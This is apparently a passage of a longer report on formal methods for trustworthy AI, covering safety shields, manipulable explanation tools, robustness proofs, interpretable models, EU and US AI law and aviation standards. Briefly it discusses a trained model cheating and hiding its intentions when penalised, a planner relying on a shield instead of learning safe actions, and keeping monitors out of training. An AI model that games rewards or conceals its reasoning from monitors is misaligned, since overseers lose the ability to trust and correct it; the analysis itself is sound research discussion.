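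The terms of access matter. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a separate arrangement from October 2026, in which six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and some of them need its approval to publish.

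Cryptographic proofs that hide a model's weights could in principle also show that a published growth rate follows from secret test scores. They would be little help with the harder part of METR's work, interpreting the evidence, because a proof can't check a judgement that nobody has expressed as a formula. Infobae reports that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

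### Who decided when a shield steps in

In the earlier road game, the shield stopped a car's planner from accelerating towards a van but permitted both holding speed and braking. Suppose it chose to brake, and a lorry behind ran into the car.

The crash would not have happened if the planner had proposed holding speed, because the shield would have allowed it. It also would not have happened if the shield had selected holding speed, or if the shield's designer had included the lorry in the model. All three pass the but-for test, so the planner's supplier, the shield's supplier and the car's maker can each blame somebody else. A passenger who asks why the car braked could get a true answer that mentions any one of these causes.

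Training can blur the boundary further. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) considers the case where a shield replaces a planner's unsafe action and the planner receives the reward for the replacement. Because the planner loses no reward for unsafe proposals, it may keep making them indefinitely, and it is then safe only with the shield attached. Penalising the unsafe proposals avoids this. Unlike the penalty on written reasoning, this penalty applies to the actions the planner proposes, so the planner can't escape it by leaving its intentions unstated.

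Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, observe that the outcomes of AI agents often result from models, tools, policies and human operators acting together. They call for tamper-evident logs and clear boundaries of responsibility. For a shield, the log should record at every step the action the planner proposed, the actions the shield permitted and the action the car took. If the shield permitted only braking, as at speed 2 with a gap of one cell, the safety rule and the model determined the car's action. If it also permitted holding speed, the rule for choosing between safe actions determined what the car did.

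A shielded car may be easier to investigate than an unshielded one, because the shield provides a list of permitted actions and a conventional neural network does not. The conflict is modest and consists of the extra work of keeping the log and agreeing in advance who is responsible for each component.

### Explanations chosen by the party under scrutiny

Accountability requires an explanation, but whoever must give it usually wants to escape blame. Cranefield and Oren cite the political scientist Andreas Schedler's distinction between accounts in the bookkeeper's sense and accounts as "legitimating tales". Such a tale can even be true, as when a lender explaining a decision mentions an applicant's debts but not their age.

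Popular explanation tools can also be made to give misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP both work by running the model on artificial variations of a real case and seeing how its output changes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built a program that could usually distinguish these artificial cases from real ones. It used race to decide real cases and a harmless fact to decide artificial ones, so the tools often reported the harmless fact as the reason.

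Al-Refai and colleagues want engineers to separate narratives that rationalise an outcome from explanations that give testable evidence. Formal methods are well suited to this because the investigator can choose the question. A verifier that has the whole program, including the part that recognises artificial cases, can determine whether changing only an applicant's race would change the decision. A regulator could also require the lender to disclose every fact that appears in at least one minimal explanation, which would stop the lender from choosing the most convenient explanation. Formal methods considerably ease this conflict of incentives if the model is small enough to verify and the investigator has access to it.

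Explanations are often hard to obtain because companies want to keep their models secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a company computed an explanation correctly from a model it had committed to in advance. This prevents the company from inventing an explanation, but the tool that generates the explanation may still have weaknesses.

### What explanations give away

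A correct explanation also reveals something about the model, whoever chooses it. Suppose a lender computes

score = 3 × income + 2 × savings − 5 × debts

and explains each decision by how quickly the score changes as each input changes. The explanation is (3, 2, −5), which is the entire formula apart from any constant. Without explanations, a rival would need several queries to work it out. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) shows that explanations of this kind also make simple neural networks much easier to copy.

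Guaranteed explanations can reveal just as much. The two abductive explanations in the earlier loan example, "income" and "savings and guarantor", together make up the lender's whole rule for approving applicants. A tax office that gave every taxpayer a full explanation of its audits would soon reveal its whole secret rule.

Explanations can also compromise the privacy of people in the training data. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick found that some explanations help an attacker determine whether a person's record was used to train a model. If the model was trained on the patients of an HIV clinic, membership alone would reveal a diagnosis. Explanations that cite influential training examples can expose the records directly.

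This conflict is a logical one, because any explanation must reveal something about the model. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide what the explanation leaves out, but not what it contains. In practice, people can limit who sees the detail. An applicant might get one short reason, while an auditor bound to secrecy examines the full model, much as METR examines Anthropic's data.

### The price of being provable

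Engineers can make a neural network easier to verify by training it with verification in mind, but this usually makes it less accurate. Interval analysis shows why. If a neuron adds up its inputs with weights *w*₁ to *wₙ*, and each input can change by up to *ε*, its result can change by up to

*ε*(|*w*₁| + … + |*wₙ*|)

If a neuron has 100 inputs that can each vary by an *ε* of 0.03, and every weight is 0.5, their weighted sum can vary by up to 1.5 in either direction. The next layer receives this wider range and may widen it further. Training that rewards narrow ranges therefore pushes the weights towards zero, including weights needed to distinguish a cat from a dog.

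The usual test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The certified figures here come from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2024). For comparison, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on images altered to fool it, without trying to make it provable:

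| Network | Largest change to a pixel | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | above 95% | almost none under attack |
| Trained for proof | 2/255 | 80% | 63%, proved |
| Trained for proof | 8/255 | 53% | 35%, proved |
| Trained against attacks | 8/255 | 94% | 74% under strong attacks, not proved |

The last two rows suggest that most of the loss comes from requiring a proof rather than from robustness itself. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the network trained against attacks was far larger and used a lot of extra data. A stronger attack might also lower the 74 per cent, while the 35 per cent is proven to hold against any attack of the stated size.

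*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) suggests that accuracy and robustness don't necessarily conflict. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in at least one pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Changes of 8/255, or about 0.03, can't turn one into the other, so a classifier could be both accurate and robust on these images, but researchers don't know how to train one that they can also verify.

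A weaker guarantee reduces accuracy less. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023), Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues added random noise to an image many times, cleaned up each copy with one existing model, classified it with another and took a vote. This gave a certified accuracy of 71 per cent on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, for alterations whose squares add up to at most 0.25. But the guarantee holds only with high probability, and certifying a single image takes thousands of runs. Better algorithms may continue to narrow the gap, so the conflict is over how much accuracy and computation a guarantee requires, and formal methods create this conflict as well as ease it.

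### Must an interpretable model be less accurate?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that models simple enough to understand are often as accurate as complex ones on tables of meaningful facts, such as medical or criminal records. This contradicts a related, common assumption that understandable models must be less accurate. Such data usually allow many different models of about the same accuracy, so at least one is likely to be simple.

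Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a secret commercial program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. A short set of rules predicts new arrests about as accurately. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- of any age with more than three earlier offences

Anyone who reads these rules can verify that they never flag a person over 20 with no earlier offences. Readers can also see that the rules treat young men differently from young women, and object. Rudin suggested that secret models remain in use partly because companies can charge for them, while nobody will pay much for a three-line set of rules.

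Later evidence supports the argument for tabular data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of interpretable model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. The interpretable models add up a separate curve for each input, so a person can see how age or income affects the result.

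The trade-off is harder to avoid in language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which almost all the weights were zero. People could trace how these models performed simple tasks, but the models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. This gives the maker of a chatbot a much better excuse for using an opaque model than the weak one available to a bank that scores loans.

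### How far the requirements support one another

Supporters of a shared formal model can fairly object that a list of conflicts is too pessimistic. The counterexample for the two cars helped with all three requirements. Engineers learned from it that a 30 m gap was unsafe, the investigator could look for causes in the run it described, and it provided the facts for an explanation.

Wing asks in *Trustworthy AI* what the equivalent of a counterexample would be for a learned model, and how engineers would use it. An altered photograph that a network misclassifies proves that the network isn't robust, but it doesn't identify a faulty line of code. Retraining on that photograph may leave thousands of similar ones misclassified. Such evidence is most useful for safety, accountability and explainability together when people can read the system it comes from.

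The reliability of evidence also depends on whether its source gains from a favourable result. A model checker isn't rewarded for one, so nobody has to worry that it will leave out a counterexample. But a model in training is rewarded, as is, in a different way, a company that writes its own risk report, and each new use of their evidence can make it less reliable. Denmark's controllers gave much more information once their reports stopped counting against them, and Google keeps its monitors out of training for a similar reason. This means that a developer who catches a model cheating has to find and fix the cause, which takes longer than penalising the model for revealing it.

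## What laws and standards accept as evidence

Companies are more likely to do slow, expensive work of this kind if a law requires it or a regulator gives them credit for it. Aviation regulators already let manufacturers replace some software tests with proofs. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States have no such provision, although several require evidence that formal methods could supply.

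### The duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives credit scoring, software that sorts job applications and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. Six articles of the Act cover most of the ground:

| Article | Requirement it mainly serves | Duty | Formal evidence that could help |
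|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Safety | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the system | Proofs that certain failures can't happen |
| 12, record-keeping | Accountability | Make the system log events automatically | A causal model that shows which variables to log |
| 13, transparency | Explainability | Give the organisations that use the system clear instructions, including its limits | The assumptions behind a proof |
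| 14, human oversight | Safety and accountability | Let a person understand, override and stop the system | A proof that the stop control always works |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Safety | Reach an "appropriate" level of each | Robustness proofs |
| 86, right to explanation | Explainability and accountability | Explain the AI's role and the main elements of a decision to the person affected | Abductive and contrastive explanations |

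The last column is an inference, because none of these articles mentions mathematical proof. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds the provider has set in advance. The technical documentation must include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A provider could add a proof to the file but would still have to run the tests.

Article 15 fits formal methods best because it covers inputs designed to make a model fail, which robustness proofs rule out. But it also requires accuracy, and networks trained to be provably robust are usually less accurate. Such training could therefore strengthen a provider's case on robustness but weaken its case on accuracy.

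The AI Act's detailed duties apply directly to a lender but not to a self-driving car, because cars and aircraft have their own safety laws and the Act leaves the detailed requirements to those. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery into the same group. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. The physical systems for which engineers have the best formal models therefore mostly fall under other regulators.

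The most useful guidance on explanations so far comes from an older law, the EU's data protection law. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the law entitles such a person to an intelligible account of how the system used their data, and that giving them a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that a company could explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

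That is close to a contrastive explanation, but it also states the size of the change, such as "an income €200 a month higher". For a simple model, a verifier can find that figure by searching for the smallest change that alters the decision.

### Late standards and later deadlines

Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are still unfinished. Article 86 was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

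The law also exempts systems already in use from the new duties until the provider significantly changes their design. For example, a provider that puts a credit-scoring model on the market in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting those duties. Some of the least documented models may therefore stay exempt for years. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.

The standards will largely determine which evidence counts. Under the European Commission's request to Europe's standards bodies, a system that conforms to an officially cited standard is presumed to meet the parts of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. If a robustness standard allowed proofs as evidence, a provider could rely on a proof without persuading each national authority separately.

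The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated that month. That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work. Good quality management does not guarantee that a network can withstand even a one-pixel change to its input. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that following the standard creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only.

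Formal evidence is more likely to have a place in the draft standards on risk management and trustworthiness, which a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists as under development. Outsiders have reason to want a say in these drafts. In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

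Standards for general-purpose models, including large language models, are further behind. The European Parliament's note reports that the Commission had not yet requested any. The Commission instead refers companies to a code of practice, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

### Liability for defective software

The AI Act regulates systems before anything goes wrong. After an injury, the more important law will often be the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which explicitly includes software and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Directive also covers software supplied as a cloud service and counts providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

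Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove a defect and a causal link to the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so an applicant wrongly refused a loan would need to rely on a different law.

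Proving a defect in a neural network could be beyond most victims, so the directive helps them in several ways. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable" form, which a huge file of machine-checked proof would not satisfy. The court then presumes a defect if:

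- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link too. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

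Suppose the driver of the lead car in the earlier crash is injured and sues the maker of the self-driving car behind. The disclosed log records a gap of 30 m at 20 m/s. If the court accepts that a planner that follows this closely is defective, it will probably presume that the defect caused the crash, because a rear-end collision is an expected result of following too closely. The claimant would then not need a causal model to prove the link.

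Suppose the lead car had hit a fallen tree and stopped dead instead of braking. The follower needed 65.4 m to stop, so it would have crashed even from a legal gap of 41 m. The short gap is then not a but-for cause of the collision, and the manufacturer could use this to challenge the presumption.

It would be only a partial defence, because the directive concerns the damage rather than the collision. With the same figures as before, the follower hits the stationary car at about 16.8 m/s from a gap of 30 m and about 14.0 m/s from 41 m, so the impact from the shorter gap has roughly 45 per cent more energy. A claimant's expert could run the same model and argue that this extra energy caused a broken neck instead of a bruise. Causal analysis could therefore help a court by splitting the vague question of whether the defect caused the injury into two questions that experts can answer by calculation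 or testing.

Responsibility scores would have less effect. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce what a company owes. A software supplier with a Shapley share of 1/3 could therefore have to pay the full amount. The scores might help when the companies later divide the cost among themselves, or when the victim was partly at fault, since that can reduce the compensation.

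A proof may even help the claimant. When a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, the directive counts any failure to do so as a factor in deciding whether it is defective. A pedestrian shield is such a product. If it fails to stop the car for a child running at 3 m/s, the manufacturer can truthfully reply that its theorem assumed nobody would exceed 2 m/s. But the child never agreed to that assumption, and the claimant's lawyer could use the disclosed proof to see exactly where the design was weak.

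Manufacturers can also escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. As verifiers improve, this defence should become harder to use for flaws that a verifier could have found.

How much this matters will depend on national courts and legislatures. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted on 4 December, five days before the deadline, that Ireland had not published a draft of its implementing law. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for such a law, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split. Italy has gone ahead alone, and according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, people harmed by AI there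 have had rights to disclosure and a rebuttable presumption of causation since September 2026.

### American rules for frontier developers

American rules for the companies that build the most capable models concentrate on what the companies disclose and who checks it. The details here come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and a Reuters report of December 2026 on the White House commitments:

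| Measure | Date | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
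| White House commitments (voluntary, six companies) | 31 December 2026 | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors |

None of these measures requires a mathematical proof, and the text of SB 53 doesn't mention one. The California law is about catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The lack of a proof requirement is understandable, because nobody can yet write "this model will not contribute to a catastrophe" as a formula, let alone verify it for a large language model.

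A developer could still volunteer narrower proofs. Under SB 53, the largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow their own published frameworks. If a company's framework promised a machine-checked proof that its agents can't run commands outside a permitted list, the state could enforce that promise. But the possible penalty would also give the company a reason not to make the promise.

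The White House plan includes minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027. Auditors will need criteria to audit against, so these standards may influence what evidence companies produce more than the commitments do.

### Where regulators already accept proofs

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and regulators in Europe and the United States accept it as a way to show that such software meets airworthiness requirements. Its supplement DO-333, published in 2011, sets out how manufacturers can use formal methods to meet some of DO-178C's objectives.

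When engineers test a function that must keep a rudder command between −25 and 25 degrees, they measure how much of its code the tests ran, since an untested branch could hide a mistake. A proof doesn't run the code, so this measure doesn't apply, and DO-333 requires other checks instead. Engineers must show that the proof fully covers each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the program contains no unintended data flows or unnecessary code. Without these checks, a function proved to keep the rudder command within its limits could also move the flaps without anyone noticing.

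The supplement requires a notation with a precise mathematical meaning and a sound method, which is one that never reports a property as true when it might be false. Engineers must state and justify every assumption, and if they rely on a tool's results without checking them another way, the tool must go through a qualification process. SobolBox, the competition entry that samples a network's inputs, would fail the soundness condition. Other verifiers that gave wrong answers in the same competition would have trouble with qualification.

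Some tests on the actual aircraft computer remain compulsory, which is a sensible answer to Fetzer's objection about hardware. Combining tests with proofs has also worked in practice. *Testing or Formal Verification*, by Yannick Moy, Emmanuel Ledinot and colleagues (2013), describes how Airbus used proofs to replace some unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately.

Railways offer a similar precedent. The standard EN 50128, replaced in 2023, "highly recommended" formal proof for the most safety-critical software. For the same software, it recommended against using AI to correct faults.

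DO-333 suits programs that people write from requirements, but a neural network has no line of code that an engineer can trace back to a requirement. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing an alternative called learning assurance, which requires evidence about the training data, the training process and the finished model. EASA's 2024 guidance lists formal methods as one possible way to check that a model behaves stably.

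In a 2023 project called ForMuLA, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried this on a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. They examined properties such as whether small input changes could cause large changes in the estimate, and whether signs of greater damage could ever increase it. Both properties can be stated precisely, and an engineer who knows nothing about neural networks can see why they matter, but an estimator that satisfied both could still be wrong by a thousand hours.

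The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is devoted to using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It describes how to choose a property, define the range of inputs and select a suitable technique, but it does not set a threshold for passing. A company could follow it carefully and prove that its network tolerates tiny changes, and the regulator would still have to decide whether that was robust enough.

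### What a regulator would need

Al-Refai and colleagues find the same gap in power systems, vehicles, computing and communication networks, where developers of AI agents have made little use of formal verification and runtime monitoring. They propose graded certification like aviation's, which would require stricter evidence for systems that could do more damage. A regulator could then ask for a proof for a system whose failure would kill people, but accept tests for a film recommender.

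To accept the proof, the regulator would have to know what had been proved. Suppose a car maker submits this claim about its pedestrian shield:

*If no pedestrian moves faster than 2 m/s, the brakes provide at least 4 m/s² and sensor data is at most one second old, the car never touches a pedestrian at a crosswalk.*

Most of the work is in checking the words around the proof:

| What the regulator has to establish | How |
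|---|---|
| The conclusion rules out the right harm | Officials and the public read it |
| Pedestrians, brakes and sensors behave as assumed | Measurements at real crossings and tests on real cars |
| The proof is correct | An independent proof checker |
| The car on the road runs the software in the proof | Signed versions, with a new proof after each relevant update |
| Somebody notices when an assumption fails | A monitor in the car, with a duty to report what it finds |

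An advantage of this format is that an official could reject the application without reading any mathematics, after an afternoon spent timing running children outside a school. The same weakness might go unnoticed in a report of ten million safe kilometres, because nobody would know how many running children the car had met. But officials can check a claim this way only if it is short enough to read. If the assumptions fill a thousand pages of logic, the regulator has to trust the company's summary of them.

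The regulator could also write the requirement itself, as vehicle regulators have already done once. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. Among other conditions, it requires the system to avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in if the time left before a collision is more than

*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. This is the time a car needs if it takes 0.35 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a difference of 10 m/s, it comes to about 1.2 seconds. Manufacturers show that they comply mainly through tests and audits of their safety documents, but an engineer could give the same formula to a verifier.

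Before anyone is hurt, people can argue about whether 0.35 seconds is too demanding or too lenient. No regulator has written a comparable formula for what a chatbot may say. For now, a regulator that wanted proofs from a chatbot's maker could get them only for the conventional software around the model.
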